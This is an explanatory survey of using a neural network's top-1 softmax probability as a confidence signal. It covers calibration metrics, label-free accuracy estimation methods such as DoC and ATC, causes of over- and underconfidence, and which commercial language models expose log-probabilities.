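# Top-1 probability as a signal of correctness: how well it tracks accuracy and when selecting by it fails

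## What is a top-1 probability, and what could it be used to select?

Top-1 probability is the largest probability that a neural network assigns to any option when it makes one prediction. An image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its classes, and a language model divides it among the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The option with the largest share is the network's best guess. Some papers call the top-1 probability the maximum softmax probability, after the function that produces it. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation, because the network calculates it anyway. People often read it as the chance that the guess is right.

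Whether that reading is safe depends partly on the use. Someone may use the number to estimate a model's accuracy on a batch of unlabeled inputs, to decide which of its answers to keep and which to pass to a person, or to choose which of several attempts at one question to return. The same number can work well for one of these uses and be useless for another.

### From raw scores to probabilities

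The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_k$ and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The guess is "cat" and the top-1 probability is 0.67. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this number as the network's confidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

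Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 0.67 is therefore relative to the available classes. Given a picture of a lorry, this classifier would still assign cat, dog and fox probabilities that sum to 1. The top-1 probability also depends on the temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. For the same picture, it is 0.51 at a temperature of 2 and 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, although the guess is still "cat".

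*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes how a language model generates text one token at a time. The model produces a vector of logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns that vector into a distribution over possible next tokens, the system picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens therefore has 500 top-1 probabilities, and none of them is the probability that the whole answer is right.

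Multiple-choice questions come closest to the classifier's case. *Instinct vs. Reflection*, a 2026 paper on models that handle both images and text, ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", restricts the next token to the option labels, and applies a softmax over only those labels. If the labels A to D had probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 in the full distribution, A's probability would rise to 0.67, because the softmax excludes the other tokens, which together had 0.40.

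### Two averages with one name

"Average top-1 probability" can be a mean over inputs or a mean over the tokens of an output. If a classifier labels 10,000 images, the mean over inputs is the average of its 10,000 top-1 probabilities. Guo and colleagues compare this mean, the average confidence, with the share of images that the network gets right. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) instead averages over tokens, pooling the log-probabilities of nearly all the tokens that a model wrote in a given test environment. Only the mean over inputs can be compared with an accuracy, because each input yields one answer that is right or wrong, while most tokens in a text are not answers.

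That paper also defines the second average inconsistently. Its text describes the log-probability of the top-1 token at each step, but its formula uses the log-probability of the token that the model wrote. These are the same only if the model always writes its most likely token. Systems usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so with the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 above, the second option would appear about one time in four. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer. According to Google Cloud's guide to generation settings, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the model always chooses the most likely token at temperature 0.

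### Scores built from token probabilities

Any number computed from these probabilities and used as a sign of correctness is a confidence score. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $n$ tokens, the plainest is the average log-probability:

$$\text{AvgLogP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The mean log-probability is at most 0, and higher means more confident. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give −0.34 in natural logarithms. Exponentiating that gives 0.71, the geometric mean of the three, which *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of computer-written code, calls length-normalized sequence probability. The reciprocal of 0.71 is the perplexity, 1.41. All three quantities rank outputs in the same order (with perplexity, lower is better), so a selector can use any of them. Without the division by the number of tokens, $n$, a selector would favour short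 outputs, because the product of the probabilities, 0.36 here, shrinks with every token added. *Functional Entropy* also tests the minimum token probability, here 0.5, on the idea that one low-probability token may be enough to spoil an answer.

Other scores use more of the distribution than the written token's share. Write $p_i(j)$ for the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, so low entropy counts as confident:

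$$H_i = -\sum_{j} p_i(j)\log p_i(j)$$

Top-k token confidence comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, whose method goes by the name DeepConf. It is the negative mean log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i(j)$$

Self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues propose, measures how far the distribution lies from a uniform one, averaged over all positions:

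$$S = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_i(j)\big)$$

A high top-k confidence is supposed to mean that the model is sure, and the score needs its minus sign for that to hold. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains that when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are very negative. Because the score is high when the runners-up are improbable, it can disagree with the top-1 probability, as two made-up distributions over three tokens show.

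| Distribution | Top-1 probability | Entropy | Top-3 confidence | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 2.03 | 0.93 |
| 0.80, 0.199, 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 2.92 | 1.82 |

The upper distribution is more confident by top-1 probability and entropy, but the lower one is more confident by top-3 confidence and self-certainty, entirely because its third token is so unlikely. In a real vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, the most likely token supplies only one of the 100,000 terms in the self-certainty sum.

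Only the maximum softmax probability is strictly a top-1 probability. Average log-probability is a mean of log top-1 probabilities if the model writes its most likely token at every step, but otherwise it includes the probabilities of less likely tokens. Entropy, top-k confidence and self-certainty describe the shape of the distribution, regardless of which token the model wrote. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about DeepConf. That paper also sets $k$ to 5 to save memory, while DeepConf originally used 20, so scores with the same name may be computed differently. Fu and colleagues use "self-certainty" for the mean of their top-k confidence over a whole output, while Kang and colleagues compute self-certainty over the full vocabulary.

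Fu and colleagues doubt that a mean over a long output summarizes it well, because a few very confident tokens can hide a stretch where the reasoning broke down. They instead average top-k confidence over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and score the output by its lowest window or by the mean of its lowest tenth of windows. Another variant, tail confidence, averages only the end of the output, for example the last 2,048 tokens. When an output is shorter than the window, the lowest window is the whole output, so windowing makes no difference. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* reports that 75% of its answered chains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

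Another score, P(True), requires asking the model a second question. It is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when shown an answer and asked whether that answer is correct.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Nobody can check this for every possible value of the confidence with a finite number of predictions, so they sort predictions into $M$ bins of equal width and compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

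$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.6, so its gap is 0.3. The 0.6 bin has no gap. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Over all ten predictions, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60, which also differ by 0.15. This overall difference can be smaller than the ECE but never larger.

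AUROC, by contrast, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ten predictions contain six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 6 pairs, the wrong one scores higher in 6, and the other 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5. Lowering every score of 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.5.

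A model that gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its probabilities can't be used to rank the answers because they are all the same. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gave 0.65 to each right answer and 0.55 to each wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, even though answers at 0.65 would always be right and answers at 0.55 would always be wrong.

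### Three jobs

*Estimating accuracy over a set.* The user averages the top-1 probability over many unlabeled inputs to estimate the share that the model got right. Errors in individual probabilities do not matter as long as they cancel out. The constant 0.7 model estimates this share perfectly, provided the new inputs are like the old ones.

*Ranking answers to different questions.* The user keeps the answers that score above some threshold and sends the rest elsewhere. Guo and colleagues mention a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. The score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones across all the questions, and AUROC measures this directly. The model that always reports 0.7 fails because any threshold keeps either all of its answers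 or none.

*Ranking candidates for one question.* In Best-of-N selection, the setting that Kang and colleagues study, a model produces N candidates for the same question and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within that question matters. A good AUROC over a mixed set of questions does not guarantee a good order within each one, because the score may reflect which questions are easy. Suppose an easy question has ten candidates, nine of them right and all scoring 0.9, and a hard question has ten candidates, one of them right and all scoring 0.5. The AUROC over all twenty is 0.90, but the candidates for each question are tied, so selecting by score is no better than choosing at random. Calibration doesn't help much either, since selecting by a calibrated score can still return the wrong candidate.

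### Who can read the probabilities

These uses require access to the model's token probabilities, which the newest commercial models often no longer provide. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's migration guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings whenever reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Sol has no "none" setting, so it does not provide log-probabilities either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, so their token probabilities appear to be available when they answer without reasoning first.

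Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025, covering the chosen token and its leading alternatives. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models returned none, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and an unsigned reply said that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped on 2.5 too, so it is unclear whether the 2.5 models still return them. Since 18 September 2026, Google (2026) has in any case limited the 2.5 models to people who had already been using them.

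Providers that return log-probabilities may return only a few per token. A developer in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for 20 per token from GPT-4.1 nano, an older OpenAI model. That is enough to compute average log-probability and top-k confidence with $k$ up to 20, but exact entropy and self-certainty need the whole vocabulary. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can compute every score here, though some serving software limits the data it returns. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a forum post about Hugging Face's model server, TGI returns log-probabilities but not raw logits. Kang and colleagues compared their scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Fu and colleagues tested five open models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-120B, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests on GPT-6 Astra.

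## Does average top-1 probability match accuracy over a set of inputs?

For a calibrated model, average top-1 probability matches accuracy, apart from random variation. On data unlike the training data, the average is usually too high, and proposed corrections work on some kinds of data but not others.

### The identity and the bound

Write $\hat p$ for the top-1 probability of a randomly chosen input. If the model is calibrated, the chance that an answer is right, given its top-1 probability, is $\hat p$ itself. Averaging over all inputs gives the identity from which Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, start:

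$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{right}\mid \hat p)\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \text{average confidence}$$

A calibrated model's average top-1 probability matches its accuracy in expectation, so the two can still differ on a finite set of inputs. If the model gave a top-1 probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 inputs, its accuracy would typically be about one percentage point away from 70%.

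For a model that isn't calibrated, ECE limits the damage. Average confidence is the mean of the bins' confidences, weighted by bin size, and accuracy is the same weighted mean of the bins' accuracies. Therefore

$$\big|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\big| = \Big|\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\big)\Big| \le \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\big| = \text{ECE}$$

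Overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel in the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but not in the ECE. The ECE equals the absolute value of that difference when every bin errs in the same direction. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested a language model with 8 billion parameters on predicting users' "likes". The model was right 53.55% of the time, with a mean probability of 0.7494 when right and 0.7202 when wrong. Its average confidence was therefore about 0.736, or 0.20 above its accuracy. Its ECE was also 0.20, so it was overconfident in more or less every bin.

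A small ECE thus guarantees that average top-1 probability is close to accuracy on the same data, but the two can also be close when the ECE is large. Suppose a model gives half its answers a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and gets 70% right in each half. Average top-1 probability and accuracy are both 0.7, but the probability is off by 0.2 in each half, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who kept only the answers at 0.9 would expect 90% of them to be right, but only 70% would be.

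The agreement in that example also depends on the mix of inputs. If 80% of the next batch fell in the 0.9 group, average confidence would rise to 0.82 while accuracy stayed at 0.70. A calibrated model's average confidence would still match its accuracy after such a change, as long as the answers at each probability were right as often as before.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Average top-1 probability is appealing as an estimate of accuracy because it needs no labels, which are expensive and often arrive late or never. Guillory and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to adopt an X-ray classifier. The hospital has plenty of images, but a radiologist would have to spend time labeling them to find out how often the classifier is right.

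The idea predates the methods that use it. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, described confidence as a model's estimate of its own accuracy when the correct labels are unavailable, and showed why softmax probability is a poor estimate. When they multiplied all the pixel values of one ImageNet photograph by a constant, the top-1 probability was 0.88 at 0.7 times the original values, 0.92 at the original values and 0.97 at 1.3 times. Brightening a batch of images could therefore raise the average top-1 probability without raising accuracy.

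Guillory and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using 12 networks trained on ImageNet and six natural variations on its test set, including video frames, sketches, artistic renditions and new photographs. Predicting that each network would keep its original accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the prediction reduced the error to 9.2 points, which captured much of the fall in accuracy but usually overestimated the accuracy that remained. The error was under 5 points on the video frames and one set of new photographs, but much larger on sketches and renditions. It was 47.6 points on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that its creators chose because a classifier got them wrong.

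*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same bias in radar detectors, which become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training, so that their average confidence overstates their performance.

### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction called difference of confidences (DoC). It needs one labelled set, usually held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The user measures accuracy and average confidence on that set, measures average confidence on the new, unlabelled set, and takes the fall in confidence as an estimate of the fall in accuracy:

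$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - \big(\text{conf}_{\text{old}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.76 and an average confidence of 0.84 on the labelled set, and an average confidence of 0.62 on new images. Confidence fell by 0.22, so the estimated accuracy on the new images is 0.76 − 0.22 = 0.54, whereas using average confidence directly would give 0.62. The correction subtracts the overconfidence of 0.08 measured on the labelled set and assumes it is the same on the new images.

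That assumption is often false, because overconfidence tends to grow as data become less like the training data. A second version of DoC therefore uses several labelled sets of artificially corrupted images to fit a straight line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. This version can account for accuracy falling faster than confidence. On the natural variations of ImageNet, the average error was 9.2 points for average confidence, 7.2 for DoC without the fitted line, and 5.0 for DoC with it.

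On ImageNet-A, the fitted version's error was still 38.9 points. Fitting the line on natural variations instead of artificial corruptions reduced the error to 29.3 points, which is still too large for a useful estimate of accuracy. DoC also made the estimates worse on two of the eight artificial corruptions, both kinds of blur.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy by counting the inputs whose top-1 probability is above a threshold, instead of averaging the probabilities. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), also starts from a labelled set of familiar data. The user chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of inputs in that set scoring above $t$ equals the model's accuracy on the set. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new inputs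 that score above the same $t$.

If a model gets 7 of 10 labelled images right, the threshold $t$ goes between the seventh and eighth highest scores. The number of images above $t$ has to match the number the model got right, but they need not be the same images. If 5 of 10 new images then score above $t$, the estimated accuracy is 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every score would not change the estimate, and the probabilities need not be calibrated. The method does assume that the share of new images above $t$ still matches the model's accuracy on them. Garg and colleagues reported estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on datasets from handwritten digits to ImageNet and the WILDS collection of real-world shifts.

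Garg and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only the classifier, the labelled old data and the unlabelled new inputs can work for every shift. For example, a hospital's new scans might all show a mark that was absent from the training data, and the classifier might answer "disease" for every one. Its accuracy is 100% if the mark is a sign of the disease and 0% if the mark is harmless and the patients are healthy. Any method must return the same estimate in both cases, because the scans, the probabilities and the old data are identical. They showed that, in general, estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data. Every method that succeeds therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not. According to the radar paper, average confidence and ATC both assume that the inputs may change but the probability of each label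 given the input does not.

### How the corrections have fared since

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on 18 combinations of image dataset and shift. The errors below are average absolute errors in percentage points. "Natural" shifts come from images that were collected differently, and "synthetic" shifts come from artificial corruption.

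| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.97 | 1.96 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 11.54 | 11.54 | 12.00 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 14.17 | 14.16 | 14.11 |
| ImageNet, natural | 5.81 | 6.28 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 8.14 | 8.96 | 2.57 |
| Living-17, natural | 22.11 | 22.43 | 11.11 |
| Living-17, synthetic | 8.96 | 9.16 | 5.35 |
| Mean of all 18 | 12.30 | 12.70 | 8.45 |

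DoC did not improve on average confidence here. Their errors are so close that the models probably had little overconfidence on familiar data for DoC to subtract, and any overconfidence on the new data appeared only there. ATC was much better on ImageNet, no better on CIFAR-10 and five times worse on MNIST. A plausible reason for the MNIST result is that when a model is almost perfectly accurate, ATC sets the threshold among the very lowest scores, so the estimate depends entirely on how that small tail of scores shifts.

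Living-17 is one of four datasets in the comparison whose natural test images show subclasses absent from training, such as new breeds of an animal that was in the training set. On all four, average confidence had an error of 19 to 22 points, and ATC had an error of 9 to 11. Garg and colleagues had already found that ATC is less accurate on new subpopulations.

Li, Zhao and colleagues' own method uses the image-and-text model CLIP alongside the classifier and measures how far the classifier's predictions agree with a blend of both models' predictions. It had the lowest mean error, 6.53 points. CLIP's knowledge seems to explain only part of the gain, because when they replaced CLIP with random predictions, the error was 8.10, still slightly below ATC's 8.45.

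Class imbalance also causes errors that can cancel out, as described above. A network trained on imbalanced classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single temperature or threshold can make average confidence match overall accuracy without fixing either error. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate correction for each predicted class. Over 197 shifts in three tasks, two with imbalanced everyday images and one with skin lesions from different clinics, this cut the error of ATC from 4.38 to 3.50 points and of DoC from 10.40 to 9.76. Combining ATC with temperature scaling did best, with an error of 2.93 points with separate corrections and 4.45 without. When the test set contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections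 reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

### Language models

The methods for image classifiers do not always work well on text. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four models from the LLaMA and OPT families. Average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and ATC's estimate differed by 20 to 25. For three of the four models, a baseline that ignored the new questions and predicted the average accuracy on the labelled tasks had a smaller error than average confidence. An error of 5 points is weak evidence that a method works if accuracy varies little between subjects.

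When a model writes out its reasoning, there is no single top-1 probability to average, so the user must choose a score for the whole output and use labelled examples to relate it to accuracy. The choice of score strongly affects how well accuracy can be estimated. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, ran nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. They set ATC's threshold on one to four of the benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the rest. The median error was 17 points when the score was average log-probability and 8 points when it was the highest entropy at any token in the output.

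Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained a small classifier to predict correctness from ten statistics of each output's entropy, and averaged its predictions over each benchmark to estimate accuracy. When they trained it on one easy and one very hard benchmark, the average error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. When they trained it on two benchmarks of medium difficulty, the range was 9 to 19 points. The error on whole benchmarks barely correlated with how well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones (R², the share of variation in one explained by a linear fit on the other, was below 0.1). They explain that the predictions are noisy but roughly calibrated, so the noise averages out over a benchmark but remains in the prediction for each answer.

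A correction may also stop working when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held a set of answers fixed for five open models, so accuracy stayed the same, and changed only the text before each answer when they measured its probability. They compared the ECE of these probabilities with the ECE of the confidence that the models stated in words. Changing the text moved the difference between the two by 0.287, about as much as the difference itself.

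The gap between average confidence and accuracy also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial language models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, by more on hard tasks, and fell below it on the easiest. Someone monitoring a model by its average confidence would therefore underestimate how much worse it does when the questions get harder.

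*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates reasoning models without labels, using agreement between answers. It set aside between 5% and 90% of the questions as too uncertain, then compared average confidence with accuracy separately for the kept and rejected answers. In both groups, average confidence followed accuracy more closely than with competing methods. This is a harder test than matching overall accuracy, because overconfidence in one group can't offset underconfidence in the other.

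### Ranking models by their average confidence

If you use average confidence on an unlabelled test set to choose between models, you may pick a less accurate one, because models differ in how overconfident they are. For example, if one model has an accuracy of 0.70 and an average confidence of 0.90, and another has an accuracy of 0.75 and an average confidence of 0.80, you would pick the first, less accurate model.

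Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested how well average confidence tracks accuracy for one model across many test sets and for many models on one test set. For one model, it tracked accuracy fairly well, with a mean R² of 0.86, although R² was only 0.54 for one network on corrupted ImageNet images. For many models, they compared the rankings by confidence and by accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation was 0.66. It was 0.81 on the ImageNet variations, 0.19 on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise.

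DoC and ATC did better on average, at 0.75 and 0.76. On ImageNet-V2, a close copy of the original test set, they reached 0.99, against 0.71 for average confidence. But both methods use each model's accuracy on labelled data, which alone should rank the models almost correctly when the new data are so similar. On the tissue slides they did worse than average confidence, at 0.05 and 0.11.

The nuclear norm of the table of probabilities (one row per input, one column per class) scored best in that comparison, at 0.88. It is high when a model is confident on single inputs and spreads its predictions over many classes, so it is lower for a model that confidently puts nearly every input in the same few classes. It becomes unreliable when most of the test set really does belong to a few classes. In a separate test of that case with a single model, average confidence and DoC were more reliable.

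For commercial language models that don't expose token probabilities, users can only average the confidence given in each model's text output. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected these confidence ratings from 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy had worse confidence scores than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right.

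## How are deep networks miscalibrated, and why?

Deep networks have mostly been overconfident, especially on data unlike their training data. The size of the calibration error varies widely between networks, and some recent image classifiers are underconfident on images like those they were trained on. Studies disagree partly because they measure calibration in different ways.

### From small networks to large ones

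Neural networks once had a good reputation for calibration. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods and found neural networks among the few whose probabilities needed no correction. Each method was trained on eight yes-or-no problems, such as whether a letter was an O, with 4,000 examples per problem. The paper's reliability diagrams group predictions into bins and plot each bin's mean prediction against its share of positive cases, so a calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. The networks' points were close to the diagonal on nearly every problem, while naive Bayes pushed its predictions towards 0 and 1 and boosted trees pushed theirs towards the middle. The diagrams show only the best-calibrated of many networks for each problem, so a typical network of the time may have been worse.

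Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were overconfident. They tested 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. ECE, measured with 15 bins, was usually between 4% and 10%. The clearest contrast came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an old design with 5 layers, got 44.9% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. A ResNet with 110 layers got only 27.8% wrong, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%. In its worst bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 35.5 percentage points.

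Two combinations had an ECE below 1%, but their networks had error rates of only 2% and 3%. Since no probability can exceed 1, average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the error rate. A low ECE on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a network would be calibrated on a harder one.

### Why training pushes probabilities towards 1

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. With unlimited data, the true probabilities would minimize this loss. But a large network trained on limited data eventually classifies almost every training example correctly, and can then reduce the loss only by raising the probabilities of answers that are already right. Guo and colleagues say this is why larger networks become more confident.

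The classifier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox illustrates the effect. Suppose it gets every training image right. On test images it has the same logits but is right only 80% of the time, and the correct class comes second whenever it is wrong. Multiplying the logits by 2 and then by 4 gives:

| Logits | Top-1 probability | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
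| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 80% |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 80% |

Training continues to enlarge the logits because this keeps lowering the training loss. The test loss falls at first and then rises, because it heavily penalizes confident errors. Accuracy does not change, so someone who watched only accuracy would not notice that the network had gone from underconfident to very overconfident.

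Guo and colleagues saw test loss and accuracy diverge in this way while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they reduced the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test loss and test error both dropped sharply. The test loss then rose for the rest of training while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping when the loss was lowest would have given better probabilities but more wrong answers.

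They also varied the design of the networks. ECE rose as they added layers to a network with 64 filters per layer, and as they added filters to a 14-layer network. Batch normalization standardizes the values passed between layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. It slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but worsened its calibration, for reasons they could not fully explain.

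Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, continued to improve calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation above, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits. By 2015, the best ImageNet models used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues claimed only that model size and weak regularization are closely related to miscalibration, not that they cause it.

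Such training pushes most top-1 probabilities close to 1. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, tested a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Nearly 92% of its top-1 probabilities were at least 0.9. For those predictions, average confidence was within about 0.01 of accuracy, so probabilities near 1 can be fairly well calibrated. They become a problem on harder data, when the network gives similar probabilities but is wrong more often.

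### Later image classifiers

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. The best were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Both were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, which fits the softmax temperature on held-out data.

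Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE. In one comparison of two ViT models, the larger had a lower error rate (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010). Size did not explain the differences between families, however. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, which are based on ResNet, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap.

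The amount of training data did not explain the differences in calibration either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest model's ECE was about 0.018 in all three cases. Training a larger BiT model for longer, however, cut its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028, much as we would expect from Guo and colleagues' explanation.

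Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture is a major cause, perhaps through how a network handles spatial structure. Their comparison can't establish this, because the model families also differ in their training. Some learned from human labels, some from social media hashtags and some from images paired with text.

They also asked whether to choose a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. In their test, the user could either accept an answer, at a cost if it was wrong, or refer it to a person for a fixed fee. One BiT model had an error rate 8 points lower than another's but an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate model was cheaper overall at every referral rate up to 70%.

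*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer models tended instead to be underconfident on ImageNet, and that the more accurate ones were worse calibrated. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but if ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average top-1 probability was about 0.77. The paper suggests that cautious predictions may be an advantage in medicine, although they would also lead a hospital to refer more correct diagnoses to a doctor than necessary.

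### Underconfidence from label smoothing

Label smoothing, a form of regularization that changes the training target, is one known cause of underconfidence. Normally the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, it is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others, so raising the top-1 probability above 0.9001 increases the loss. A network that reached this target on new images and was right 97% of the time would be underconfident by about 7 percentage points.

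Minderer and colleagues found strong underconfidence in only one of the model families they examined, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was also the only one trained with label smoothing. Corrupting the images could improve its calibration, because its accuracy fell towards its low confidence. They separately trained one architecture with different amounts of smoothing, and the best amount depended on how badly they corrupted the test images. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level of corruption. They concluded that smoothing lowers confidence on all images without making the probabilities better reflect which images are hard.

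### Data unlike the training data

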